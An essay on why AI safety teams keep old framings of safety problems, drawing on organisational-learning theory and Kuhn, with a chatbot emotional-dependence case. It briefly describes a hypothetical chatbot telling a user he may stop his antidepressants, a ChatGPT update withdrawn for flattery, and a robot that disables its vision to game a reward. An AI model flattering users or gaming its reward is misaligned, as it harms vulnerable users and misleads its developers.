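# Why AI Organisations Resist New Framings of Safety Problems, and What Lets Them Change

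## What a problem framing is and how to recognise resistance to a new one

AI safety is research and engineering aimed at preventing or reducing harm from artificial intelligence. Four kinds of organisation do most of the work. Companies that build AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, employ safety teams that test models and train them to behave as intended. Non-profit groups test the same models from outside. University researchers develop methods and theory, and some governments run their own institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Only the company that built a model can retrain it, and outsiders often need the company's help to study the model properly. When the non-profit lab Transluce published a large test of chatbots in August 2026, it had signed legal agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and relied on them for data and access that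 the public does not have.

AI organisations disagree about what the safety problem is as well as how to solve it. A problem framing is a statement of what the problem is, and it determines what counts as a cause, a solution and evidence of progress. Reframing means replacing or widening that statement. A safety team that rejects a new framing may be right, since many new framings are bad. Or it may be keeping the old one because its members are used to it, are good at working within it or benefit from it. Only the second case is resistance, but the two can look similar from outside.

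### The four parts of a framing

*Framing* (Entman, 1993), a paper on political communication, describes framing as selecting some aspects of a situation and making them more prominent. In Entman's account, people use a frame to define a problem, diagnose its causes, make moral judgements and suggest remedies. An AI safety team also needs a measure of progress, because it has to decide when a model is good enough to release. The team has mostly settled the moral judgement once it has chosen which harm to work on, so its framing has four parts: the harm, its cause, the remedy and the measure of progress.

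Entman illustrates framing with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When told that the first programme would save 200 people, 72% chose it over a gamble with the same average outcome. When told that 400 people would die under it, 22% did. The experiment shows that wording can change which of two fixed options people choose. Inside an organisation, a framing also affects which options people come up with.

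An organisation can profess one idea of safety and act on another. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, borrow a distinction from philosophy between the manifest concept, which people believe they apply, and the operative concept, which governs what they do. They argue that many safety researchers would accept that any research aimed at reducing harm from AI belongs to the field, yet the community often treats work on bias, misinformation and privacy as marginal. A company's published principles are therefore weak evidence of its framing compared with its budgets, its hiring and the tests that can stop a release.

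### One failure, two framings

Suppose a man who has lost his job talks to a chatbot every night for two months. He has begun to ignore his friends' calls because, he writes, the chatbot understands him better. One night he asks whether he can stop taking his antidepressants, and the chatbot replies that he knows his own body best. He stops without asking his doctor and becomes seriously ill. The company that runs the chatbot can describe this failure in at least two ways.

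| | Forbidden content | Relationship between user and product |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | A reply that no chatbot should give | A user who trusts the chatbot over his doctor and has nobody left to contradict it |
| Cause | A gap in the model's training or in its filters | Product design: memory of past talks, a warm persona, a business target that counts return visits |
| Remedy | Train the model to decline; add a filter | Change the design and the target; steer users back to other people |
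| Measure of progress | Share of acceptable replies to test prompts | What happens to users over months |
| Responsible team | Content policy and model training | Product design, clinical research, senior management |
| "Solved" when | The model passes the prompts | Heavy users keep their friends and check serious advice elsewhere |

Suppose the company chooses the first framing, writes a thousand prompts about stopping medication, raises the share of acceptable replies from 80% to 99% and closes the case. The man now gets a polite refusal when he asks about his pills, but he still talks to the chatbot every night. Under the second framing, most of the problem remains. The refusal may even hurt him, since *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) points to emerging evidence that abrupt refusals can distress users.

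Researchers have proposed the second framing. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers and companion chatbots, contrasts earlier safety tests, which used separate high-risk prompts, with later work on how a system manages a relationship, including how a user can leave it. Picano and Niyato (2026), in *Shielded Trajectory Sampling for Personalized Relational Safety in Conversational AI*, express the idea mathematically. They divide the relationship into five stages, from using the chatbot as a tool to letting it displace human relationships. The system cannot observe the stage directly, so it estimates it from the user's messages. It then considers plans, which are sequences of reply types. A plan is acceptable if, under every model of the user that the designers consider plausible, the probability of staying out of the harmful stages for a set number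 of turns is at least 1 − δ, where δ is the risk the designers tolerate. A reply that is harmless when read alone can therefore fail because no acceptable plan begins with it.

Picano and Niyato tested the planning in simulation, so their results show that the framing can be made precise, but not whether real users move through such stages. Their remedy is still for the model to choose better replies. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) looks for an earlier cause, in the people who build and deploy the model. It accepts that safeguards inside the model are necessary but argues that they are not enough, because the developer picks the risk categories, sets the thresholds and then judges its own safeguards sufficient.

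### Changes of method, of measure and of framing

A team changes its method when it replaces a filter with a better one and tests it on the same thousand prompts. It changes its measure when it assesses the same harm differently, such as by scoring whole conversations instead of single replies. It changes its framing when it revises its view of what the harm is or what causes it, and it then usually has to change the remedy and the measure as well.

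A new measure can change whether a system is judged successful without reframing the problem. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports research finding that chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer users to help. A company would therefore report success if it scored recognition, but not if it counted referrals. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes another change of measure, together with a new method. The company gave ChatGPT short notes on earlier warning signs and tested it on cases in which danger becomes clear only gradually. Safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases improved by 50% within long conversations and by 39% across separate ones. The tests covered more of a user's interaction with the model, but OpenAI still counted how often the model gave the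 intended safe reply, and the harm was still an acute emergency.

Some changes fall between these categories. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) announced that the company was adding emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. It described the worrying pattern as exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of a user's relationships, wellbeing or obligations, which is very close to the harm in the right-hand column above. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which reports the test results, lists emotional reliance under "disallowed content", in the same table as hate and extremism. The share of replies free of disallowed output rose from 0.507 for the August model to 0.976 for the October one. OpenAI seems to have recognised a new harm and measured it with an existing instrument, though this is an inference from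 the table and OpenAI does not describe the change in those terms. The company also changed the product, adding reminders to take breaks during long sessions.

### How training on human feedback works

Many disputes about framing in AI safety involve a training technique called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers start with a language model that has learned to predict text from a vast collection of writing. They usually train it on some examples of good answers before applying RLHF.

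1. The model writes two or more answers to the same request, and a person marks the better one.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score r. A standard formula puts the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B at 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%.
3. Developers adjust the language model by trial and error so that its answers earn high scores. They subtract a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point, because the reward model is only an approximation, and a model that strays too far can find answers that score well and are bad.
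4. They may collect new comparisons on the adjusted model's answers and repeat the process.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the technique is useful because, on complex language tasks, people find it easier to judge an answer than to write a good one. But a rater who sees only one conversation cannot know that the user has come back every night for two months, and unless developers collect other data, the score will not reflect it. Raters who like to hear that they are right may also reward flattery, the fault for which OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update in 2025.

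### From superintelligence to deployed chatbots

The field's main framings followed one another over about two decades. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that machines far more intelligent than people would raise ethical problems quite distinct from those of existing software. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field to him and to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, for whom the central harm was existential risk, meaning human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, moved the focus to accidents, which it attributed to badly chosen objectives, objectives that are impractical to check often, and faults in the learning process. Its running example was a cleaning robot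 that might disable its own vision if rewarded for seeing no mess. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (2016), Olah explained the move by calling most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative". According to *Mind the Gap!*, later work on alignment, interpretability (explaining a model from its internal computations) and control (constraining harmful behaviour) grew from that agenda. As companies released language models to the public, their safety teams began to address forbidden content and misuse, and by 2025 OpenAI's standard tests also covered users' emotional dependence.

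The older framings stayed in use as newer ones arrived, and other lines of work continued throughout. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, from a search that ended in November 2023. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers in data, an engineering concern that doesn't depend on a theory of superintelligence.

### When persistence counts as resistance

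Keeping a framing counts as resistance only if the people who kept it had access to evidence against it, and if habit, skills, incentives or status explain their behaviour better than their arguments do.

Access means the evidence was available to people who could have acted on it, for instance as an internal warning or a published result in their field. Anything that became clear only afterwards does not count. Rein and Schon (1991), in *Frame-reflective policy discourse*, identified a difficulty that applies here. In long-running policy disputes, the parties disagree about the nature of their disagreement, and evidence rarely settles it. A survey showing that heavy users of a chatbot see less of their friends looks like a safety finding to someone who holds the relationship framing, but a content team may regard it as a fact about loneliness that is outside its responsibility. That team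 still had access to the evidence, so whether it was resisting the new framing depends mainly on the second condition.

If people hold a framing because of the arguments for it, they should be able to answer the main objection and say what would change their minds, and people with nothing at stake should find the case about as convincing as they do. If skills or incentives keep the framing in place, we should expect opinion to divide by job and training, and its holders to demand proof of a new framing that they never required for their own. A motive alone proves little. *The Conscience Fallacy* implies that a developer that judges its own safeguards has an interest in risk categories it can satisfy, but people who propose new framings may also hope for funding and standing.

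Any apparent resistance to a new framing may have other explanations, and the chatbot case gives some support to each of the following. The framing may be wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that signs of emotional dependence go with heavy use, but lonely people may simply use chatbots more. The framing may also be vague. Clinicians who judged ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time, so a team that trained a model on such judgements would be training it partly on noise. Finally, the drawbacks of acting on the framing may outweigh the benefits. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users, or 1,500 in every million, show possible signs of heightened attachment, and following them for months would mean keeping intimate records.

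A company may also reject a framing as untestable, though this defence can weaken with time. Transluce ran more than 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users and 77 variants of AI models, and scored them on 14 behaviours that it had defined with over 30 clinical experts. A company can no longer say that nobody knows how to test long conversations about a mental-health crisis, although it can still object that simulated users can't show whether a real person would lose friendships.

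The 2016 change shows how the test works. Amodei and colleagues started from problems ready for experiments rather than from superintelligence because, they said, extreme scenarios can lead to speculation that lacks precision. Their choice also suited people trained in machine learning, so one could have predicted it from their skills too. But it would count as resistance only if their skills explained it better than their argument does, and they don't. The same caution applies when Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh warn that tying safety to existential risk may create resistance to safety measures among people who doubt such predictions. Someone who rejects a measure because they doubt the prediction behind it is disagreeing. They would be resisting if they had seen good evidence that the measure also prevents failures in present systems and still refused it because they would lose their budget by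 adopting it.

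## Theories of organisational learning: how success makes an approach hard to leave

A team can stay with an inferior method even if nobody on it is stubborn or has anything to gain by staying. Researchers who study organisations have argued since the 1980s that ordinary learning from experience is enough to cause this. People repeat what works and get better at it, so a method they have practised for years gets better results than a superior one they have barely tried. These theories draw on manufacturers, consultancies and other firms, and most assume that results will eventually show which method is better. That assumption often fails in AI safety, so some of the theories' conclusions do not hold there.

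### The competency trap

Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, use "routines" to mean an organisation's procedures, strategies and technologies, and the beliefs that support them. Routines pass on the lessons of the past to people who did not live through it. For example, a new member of a chatbot company's safety team learns that the team tests models with a thousand prompts, but perhaps not why anyone thought prompts were the right test.

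Organisations learn which routine gives the best results and, at the same time, get better at whichever routine they use. Research on aircraft production in the 1930s and 1940s measured the effect of practice. The labour cost of the nth airframe was roughly C₁ × n^−a, where C₁ is the cost of the first airframe and a is a constant. If a is 0.32, the cost falls by about 20% each time total output doubles. The results of two routines therefore depend on how much the organisation has practised each one, as well as on how good each one is.

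A competency trap occurs when an organisation gets good results with an inferior procedure, keeps using it, and so never gets enough experience with a superior procedure to make it rewarding to use. Levitt and March give the standard typewriter keyboard and the petrol engine as familiar examples.

An example with invented numbers shows how the trap works. Suppose a method's payoff is its potential multiplied by the organisation's skill at it. The old method has a potential of 10 and the new one has a potential of 15, but the organisation's skill is 0.9 at the old method and only 0.4 at the new one. Each use of a method adds 0.1 to the organisation's skill at that method, up to a maximum of 1. The table shows what happens if the organisation uses only one method throughout.

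| Round | Old method: payoff | New method: payoff | Old method: total | New method: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| 2 | 10 | 7.5 | 19 | 13.5 |
| 3 | 10 | 9 | 29 | 22.5 |
| 4 | 10 | 10.5 | 39 | 33 |
| 5 | 10 | 12 | 49 | 45 |
| 6 | 10 | 13.5 | 59 | 58.5 |
| 7 | 10 | 15 | 69 | 73.5 |

The new method yields more per round from round 4 and more in total from round 7, but an organisation that always picks the method with the higher current payoff never tries it. In round 1 it compares 9 with 6 and chooses the old method. In round 2 it compares 10 with 6, because it has practised only the old method. The comparison stays the same in every later round, and each time the old method is the better choice for that round.

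A short trial can make things worse. Suppose the organisation is fully skilled at the old method and tries the new one for two rounds. It earns 13.5 instead of 20, and a third round would bring only 9 instead of 10. Its managers go back to the old method, and they now have data to justify it. If they had continued through the third round, the fourth would have brought 10.5 instead of 10, giving them a reason to stay with the new method.

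According to Levitt and March, the trap is weaker when the new method has much greater potential than the old one, or when skill in the new method grows quickly. A new method with a potential of 26 would yield 10.4 on its first use, and the organisation would switch at once. If each use added 0.3 to skill, the new method would yield 10.5 in the second round, so even a brief trial would show its advantage. Deciding quickly which method to use strengthens the trap, because the organisation commits itself before it has practised the alternatives.

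The table also assumes the organisation knows what each method currently returns. In practice it has to estimate this from a few results, some of them lucky. Suppose it tries two new methods once each, and both return 10 on average, but one happens to return 13 and the other 7. It keeps using the first, so later results correct its overestimate, but it drops the second and never finds out that its estimate was too low. This is the hot stove effect, named after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove once and afterwards avoided cold ones too. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) offers it as an alternative to explaining resistance to change by traits such as risk aversion. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the argument to learners who use an option less when they think it is worse, rather than avoiding it altogether.

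A team caught in either of these ways is resisting, in the sense defined earlier, only if it has access to evidence for the other method, such as another company's results.

### March's simulation of exploration and exploitation

March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, describes the trap as part of a broader trade-off between exploitation, which improves what an organisation already does, and exploration, which searches for something different. The returns from exploitation are positive, close and predictable, whereas those from exploration are uncertain, distant and often negative. An organisation that learns from its results therefore tends to shift effort towards exploitation, even though it needs both to survive.

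The paper also contains a computer simulation, which is about shared beliefs instead of skill. It runs as follows.

1. Reality has 30 dimensions, each set at random to 1 or −1. They work like 30 yes-or-no questions with correct answers.
2. The organisation has 50 members. On each question a member starts with the belief 1, −1 or 0 (no opinion), each equally likely, so the average member has ten right answers, ten wrong ones and ten blanks. There is also an organisational code, meaning the official beliefs that an organisation keeps in its rules, training and customs. The code starts with no opinion on anything.
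3. In each period, members learn from the code. Where the code has an opinion and a member's belief differs from it, the member adopts the code's belief with probability p1. A high p1 means fast socialisation.
4. The code learns from members, but only from those who have more right answers than it does. If the majority of this better-informed group disagrees with the code on a question, the code stays as it is with probability (1 − p2)^k. Here k is the number in the group who differ from the code minus the number who don't. If p2 is 0.1 and k is 5, the code changes with a probability of 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.
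5. The cycle repeats until all the members and the code hold identical beliefs. With nobody left who disagrees, nothing can change after that. March ran the simulation 80 times for each setting and recorded the share of questions that the code had right.

Fast socialisation led to less knowledge in the end. If a member is right about something the code has wrong, and the code stays wrong for three periods, the chance that the member still holds the correct belief depends on p1. It is 0.1³, or one in a thousand, when p1 is 0.9, and 0.9³, or 73%, when p1 is 0.1. The code can improve only by copying members who disagree with it, and fast socialisation converts them before the code can copy them. The code's knowledge was by far the highest when the code learned quickly from members and they were slow to learn from it.

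Each member nevertheless has a reason to learn fast, because the code is usually closer to the truth than the average member is. March found that organisations in which some members had a p1 of 0.9 and the rest 0.1 ended up with more knowledge than organisations with the same average p1 and no variation. Before beliefs converged, the slow learners had contributed most of the improvement, but the fast learners had gained most from it. A researcher who keeps to an unpopular framing of AI safety may be in a similar position to the slow learners. If the framing is right, colleagues benefit, but the researcher has spent years out of step with the organisation.

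March then added turnover to the model, giving every member a probability p3 of being replaced in each period by a newcomer with random beliefs. When socialisation was fast, a moderate rate of turnover improved the code. The newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced, but the code already contained most of what the old members knew, and a few newcomers held correct beliefs where the code was wrong. When socialisation was slow, turnover made the code worse, because members left before the organisation could use what they knew.

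Turnover mattered most when reality changed. March gave each of the 30 answers a 2% chance of reversing in every period. Without turnover, the code improved at first, but then members' beliefs converged while reality kept changing, and the code's accuracy fell to no better than chance. When 10% of members were replaced in each period, the code stayed moderately accurate. March notes that turnover would help much less if the organisation hired people who already agreed with the code. An AI company that recruits from university groups trained in its own approach could therefore replace many of its staff and still keep its framing.

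March reports that the simulation's general pattern does not depend on the number of members or questions. The simulation shows what follows from its rules and does not measure any real organisation, so it leaves open whether real employees adopt official beliefs fast enough for the effect to matter.

### The myopia of learning

*The Myopia of Learning* (Levinthal and March, 1993) examines what learning from experience causes organisations to overlook. Experience is confusing, so organisations simplify it by dividing work among departments that each track their own results. A marketing department can then see whether a campaign worked without accounting for everything that changed in production. But problems that span departments become hard to notice. In a chatbot company, the content team may count unacceptable replies and the product team may count return visits, while nobody checks whether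 heavy users are losing their friends.

Organisations also specialise, and a fix at one level then removes the pressure to change at another. Levinthal and March give the example of a defence manufacturer that responds to cuts in the American military budget by selling to foreign armed forces. Sales recover, so the firm does not have to reconsider its dependence on weapons. Likewise, if a safety team adds a filter after every complaint about a chatbot, the complaints stop, and senior managers have less reason to reconsider the product's design. Each improvement within the old framing makes the search for a new one seem less urgent.

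They describe three kinds of short-sightedness that result:

- **Distant times.** Learning favours the short run. Ford became so efficient at making the Model T that it had to close its factory for a considerable time to change over to the Model A.
- **Distant places.** Learning favours effects close to the learner. The organisation that explores bears the costs, but others can copy what it discovers, so each has a reason to wait for someone else to go first. If an AI company spent two years developing a good test for emotional dependence, its competitors could adopt the test soon after publication.
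- **Failures.** People see fewer failures as they become more competent, and they tend to credit their successes to ability and blame their failures on luck. Organisations also promote people who have succeeded, some of whom were lucky. Senior managers are therefore likely to underestimate risks.

Levinthal and March call the resulting overuse of exploitation the success trap. They also describe a failure trap, in which an organisation abandons each new idea when it disappoints and moves to the next. Most new ideas are bad, and even good ones perform poorly until people have practised them. Managers' expectations also fall slowly after disappointments, so the organisation keeps judging new ideas as failures. A safety team that reframed its problem every six months might never become good at solving any version of it. Levinthal and March consider the success trap more common, but they argue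 from theory and examples. Other researchers have since used experiments and company records to test whether success causes persistence.

### Single-loop learning, double-loop learning and defensive routines

The Harvard professor Chris Argyris studied what people say to each other when something goes wrong. *Teaching Smart People How to Learn* (Argyris, 1991) uses a thermostat to distinguish two kinds of learning. Single-loop learning corrects errors within existing goals and assumptions, as a thermostat does when it turns on the heat whenever a room falls below 68 degrees Fahrenheit. Double-loop learning revises the goals and assumptions themselves. The thermostat would be doing this if it could ask why it was set at 68 degrees, and whether another temperature would heat the room more economically.

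A chatbot company that raises its share of acceptable replies from 80% to 99% is doing single-loop learning. It would be doing double-loop learning if it asked whether acceptable replies were the right thing to count. Reframing a problem is always double-loop learning, but double-loop learning doesn't always lead to a better framing or a safer product. A company that decides its safety target is too strict and lowers it is also doing double-loop learning, because it has revised a goal.

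Argyris (1982) argues in *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems* that most learning in organisations is single-loop, because quality controls and audits exist to keep performance within limits that managers have already set. He describes a large newspaper whose senior managers treated one another as rivals. Most believed a clearer structure and a tighter financial information system would solve the problem. A year after they introduced both, some errors had disappeared, but the harder ones were hidden inside the new system. The managers who had most opposed working on the rivalry admitted that the system had made people less likely to deal with that problem. A new safety dashboard could have the same effect in an AI company if the staff's real disagreement was about what it should measure.

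Argyris thinks successful professionals are especially bad at double-loop learning because they have seldom failed and so have had little practice learning from failure. His evidence comes from 15 years of studying management consultants. In one case, a manager called a meeting to review a project because he thought it could have gone better, though the client was largely satisfied. He had the meeting recorded, invited an outside consultant and asked the team to criticise his own performance. They did so for about three hours, and he accepted several of their points. When he then asked what they might have done wrong themselves, they blamed the client and their managers, and the best suggestion anyone made was that the team should promise less.

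An organisation can turn such reactions into habits that outlast any one meeting. Argyris (1998), in *Organizational Behavior*, defines organisational defensive routines as actions, policies or procedures that protect people from embarrassment or threat and also prevent them from discovering the causes of that embarrassment or threat. His main example is the mixed message, such as telling an employee to be creative but careful. The sender acts as if the message were not contradictory, and makes it impossible to discuss either the contradiction or the fact that it can't be discussed. An AI company would be sending a mixed message if it told researchers to raise any safety concern they liked but never to delay a launch. A researcher who thought the company had misdefined the problem could not press the point without suggesting that the invitation to raise concerns was insincere.

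This theory can explain away almost any disagreement. When Argyris told one group of professionals what rules they seemed to be following, they found the rules abhorrent, and he reports that they almost always confirmed the rules in defending themselves. But people who had been wrongly accused would defend themselves too. He also allows that the consultants' complaints about their client may have been true, but objects that they never tested them. By the same standard, an AI safety team that rejects a new framing is reasoning defensively only if it refuses to test its own view.

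### What changes when feedback is weak

These theories assume different amounts of feedback. In the worked example, the organisation sees a payoff after every round, measured in the same unit for both methods. In March's simulation, neither the members nor the code observes reality directly, but the program uses the correct answers to decide which members the code learns from. A safety team has no correct answers to check against, so it has to judge who is right from test scores, arguments and reputations.

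How much feedback a team gets depends on the harm. A team can find out within hours whether a model gives instructions it should refuse to give. Evidence that a chatbot causes people to lose friends takes months to collect. Teams get no direct feedback on harms from systems that nobody has built yet.

When disasters are rare, a company's safety record provides very little evidence about whether it is using the better safety method. Suppose that one method leaves a 1% chance of disaster each year and a better one leaves 0.1%. The chance of ten years without a disaster is about 90% with the worse method and 99% with the better one. Someone who initially thought a company was equally likely to be using either method should, after ten years without a disaster, put the chance that it is using the better one at only 52%. Levinthal and March make the same point about nuclear safety. Because nuclear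 disasters are rare, they expect most people who work to prevent one to become overconfident. This is a deduction, and they give no measurements of engineers' confidence.

A long run without disasters also makes whatever the team is doing look effective. Levitt and March call it superstitious learning when people feel strongly that they have learned something but have misjudged how their actions affect results. An organisation that always succeeds comes to rely on the routines it happened to start with. If early AI safety teams chose their methods partly for convenience, years without a catastrophe would strengthen their confidence in those methods, whether or not the methods had prevented anything.

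Levitt and March suggest supplementing scarce experience with hypothetical histories, or accounts of events that might have happened. Tests with simulated users, such as Transluce's, do something similar for chatbots. They provide far more cases than real emergencies would, but they also introduce errors because the events are imaginary. What a team simulates also depends on how it frames the problem, so a team that thinks the harm lies in single replies will simulate single requests.

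The conclusion that practice keeps a method in place still holds when feedback is weak, and the effect may be stronger. A safety team needs feedback only on a test to become skilled at it, and it gets plenty of that. If nobody can observe the harm itself, nobody can see a better method's advantage in round 4 either. March's conclusion that members' beliefs converge also holds, because people can adopt the official view without evidence that it is correct.

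His remedies, slow socialisation and turnover, are less certain to work. Suppose an organisation's code learns from the people it promotes, and promotion is unrelated to being right. The code will then get about half the answers right, as it would by guessing, whether socialisation is fast or slow. Slow socialisation and turnover still preserve a variety of views, which may be useful if good evidence arrives later, but they don't make the code more accurate in the meantime. If the organisation promotes people for high scores on its existing tests, the code will come to reflect whatever those tests reward.

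A new framing usually brings a new measure, which neither the worked example nor the simulation covers. The example compares payoffs of 9 and 6 on a single scale. A programme that helped lonely users to keep their friends might not raise the share of acceptable replies, so a content team would record it as a failure however well the company ran it. Levitt and March recognise that experience is a poor guide at this level. People can change their procedures without changing the beliefs behind them, and supporters of a policy tend to conclude from its failure that the organisation didn't pursue it vigorously enough.

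The theories therefore give good reasons to expect AI safety teams to keep their framings, but much weaker grounds for calling this a mistake. A team will keep its approach whether it is in a competency trap or has the better method, so telling the two cases apart requires independent evidence about the alternative.

### When staying with the old approach is rational

The worked example assumes that the new method is better, but a real organisation cannot know this in advance. Suppose instead that the organisation has full skill at the old method, which yields 10 per round, and that the new method has a potential of 15 if it is good and 8 if it is bad. The organisation needs to use the new method for three rounds to find out which it is, and returns to the old method if the new one is bad.

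Over ten rounds, a good new method earns 18.5 more than the old one, and a bad one loses 18 before the team gives it up. Trying a new method is worthwhile on average only if it has more than a 49% chance of being good. Over 20 rounds, the gain from a good method rises to 68.5, and the required chance falls to 21%. An organisation that expects its product to change completely within a year therefore has a better case for keeping a familiar method than one planning for a decade.

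A team has more reason to keep its current method when feedback is weak. If it could never tell whether the new method was good, switching would commit it for all 20 rounds, and it would lose 56.8 if the method was bad. The new method would then need a 45% chance of being good for switching to be worthwhile, instead of 21%. Better measurement would therefore justify trying ideas that a careful team should otherwise reject.

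A larger possible gain, by contrast, makes switching easier to justify. If a good new method prevented catastrophes and had a potential of 100, a slightly more than 3% chance that the method was good would justify the switch, even without feedback. This is part of the appeal of framings about human extinction. But anyone who proposes a framing can claim enormous stakes, and the calculation is only as good as the reasons for believing both the stakes and the probability.

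Patience can also be rational. Levitt and March warn that organisations that make frequent small changes alter the situation before they have understood it, and are likely to drift at random instead of improving. A trial can also do harm itself. In the table, the organisation loses 3 units in the first round of the new method, and for a safety team that loss might mean users are less well protected while the team learns. The organisation can avoid some of this harm by running both methods at once, for instance by giving the new work to a separate group, but it then has to fund both.

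The best time to reconsider a method may be just after skill at it has lost value. Suppose a new generation of AI models makes a team's filters and test prompts much less effective, and the team's skill at its old method falls from 1 to 0.5. The old method now yields 5 and the new one still yields 6, so even an organisation that looks only at current results will switch. If it first spends one round rebuilding its old skill to 0.6, the two methods yield the same, and after another round the old one is ahead again.

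## Theories of scientific change and the dispute over whether alignment has a paradigm

An organisation has less reason to keep an old method once its skill at that method has lost value. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, the historian of science Thomas Kuhn (1962) makes a similar argument about whole research fields. He compares research with manufacturing, where new tools are expensive, and argues that scientists also replace their tools only when the old ones have clearly stopped working. AI safety researchers use his term "paradigm" when they argue about whether AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, has one yet.

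### From competing schools to crisis

In Kuhn's account, a paradigm begins as an achievement that other researchers copy. It must be impressive enough to draw them away from rival approaches and must leave them plenty of problems to solve. They then use it as their model of a good problem and a good solution.

Before a field has a paradigm, it is in what Kuhn calls the pre-paradigm stage. In the early eighteenth century, there were almost as many theories of electricity as there were leading experimenters. Some of them thought electricity was a fluid and tried to bottle it, which led to the Leyden jar, a glass vessel that stores charge. Benjamin Franklin's explanation of the jar was the best argument for his theory, although he never fully explained why two negatively charged bodies repel each other. Once most researchers had accepted the theory, they stopped arguing about first principles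 and ran more precise experiments.

Kuhn calls work within an accepted paradigm "normal science" and compares it to solving puzzles, because researchers choose problems that they have good reason to think they can solve. Important problems, such as curing cancer, are often not puzzles in this sense, because they may have no solution. A field can neglect an important problem because nobody can state it in the field's terms. For example, a team whose tools score single chatbot replies can't use them to describe a user's gradual loss of friends.

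An anomaly is a result that the paradigm gave researchers no reason to expect, and they can easily miss it. Kuhn cites an experiment in which the psychologists Bruner and Postman showed people playing cards for brief but gradually longer periods. Some cards were the wrong colour, such as a red six of spades. At short exposures, people almost always took these for normal cards without hesitating. Most noticed the problem eventually, but even at 40 times the exposure people needed to identify normal cards, more than 10% of the altered cards still went unidentified.

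Most anomalies cause no alarm. An anomaly is more likely to lead to a crisis if it casts doubt on something fundamental, blocks a practical use or remains unsolved for a long time despite the efforts of good researchers. In a crisis, researchers propose many incompatible repairs and debate the foundations of their field. Sometimes they solve the problem within the old paradigm or leave it for a later generation. Otherwise they adopt a new paradigm, but they don't give up the old one until they have a replacement. If AI safety works in the same way, evidence against a framing will seldom be enough to change it. Critics will also need to offer an alternative that people can work with.

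### Why rival groups judge evidence differently

People who hold different paradigms often disagree about which problems a theory has to solve. Many of Newton's contemporaries rejected his physics because he described gravitational attraction without explaining its cause, which Aristotle and Descartes had tried to do. Newton's followers stopped asking what caused it. Chemists who accepted Lavoisier's theory of combustion likewise gave up an older explanation of why metals resemble one another. In both disputes, the losing side was right that the new theory left something unexplained.

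The two sides may also use the same words differently. Some people called Copernicus mad for proposing that the earth moved, but part of what they meant by "earth" was something that stays still. Kuhn called such mismatches incommensurability. Each group defends its paradigm by standards learned from that paradigm, so the argument is circular and cannot compel anyone who starts from a different one. The chatbot company's content team and the supporters of the relationship framing would argue this way, because each has its own measure of progress. Interpretability researchers similarly disagree about whether to judge work by how well it explains a model or by whether it improves safety results, as *The pragmatic interpretability trap* complains.

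Kuhn nevertheless thinks evidence matters. Scientists are most likely to change their minds when a new theory solves the problem that caused the crisis, is much more precise than the old one, or correctly predicts something surprising. When Fresnel proposed that light was a wave, his opponent Poisson showed that the theory implied a bright spot at the centre of a disc's shadow, which seemed absurd. Fresnel demonstrated that the spot existed, and French opposition soon collapsed.

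Such cases are extremely rare, and the first supporters of a paradigm usually have to commit to it before the best evidence exists. Copernicus's system predicted the planets' positions little better than the ancient earth-centred one until Kepler improved it decades later. Demanding decisive proof at the outset would therefore have blocked some good theories, but also many bad ones.

### What a field gains from resistance

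For 60 years after Newton's first calculation, his theory gave only half the observed motion of the moon's perigee, the point in its orbit closest to the earth. Some people proposed changing the law of gravity, but most mathematicians kept looking for an error in how they had applied it. In 1750, Clairaut found one. Mercury's orbit also disagreed with Newton's theory, and astronomers were just as patient with that discrepancy. This time the theory was wrong, and Einstein's general relativity eventually replaced it. Researchers could not tell from either discrepancy alone whether the theory was wrong or they had misapplied it.

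Kuhn concludes that a field benefits when its members do not give up a paradigm too easily. A scientist who stopped to examine every anomaly would get little done, and a field that changed its framework after every anomaly would never find out how much any one framework could explain. Persistence also makes anomalies more informative, because when skilled people have failed for years to solve a problem with the old tools, the tools are more likely to be at fault.

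Kuhn uses "resistance" for any refusal to change paradigm. In the narrower sense defined earlier, the mathematicians who trusted Newton's theory were not resisting, because they had good reason to trust it. But a field may also gain from people who stick to an old approach out of habit or self-interest, as long as they keep testing it while others develop a new one. March's slow learners helped their organisation in a similar way, by preserving a variety of beliefs.

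These benefits depend on what people do while they hold on to a framing. The mathematicians knew about the error in the moon's predicted motion and worked on it. A team that only adds a filter after each complaint learns nothing about the limits of its framing. The framing must also be precise enough to be shown wrong. Newton's followers could say exactly how far the moon was from its predicted position, whereas a team that expects its model to be "generally safe" can reconcile that expectation with almost any result.

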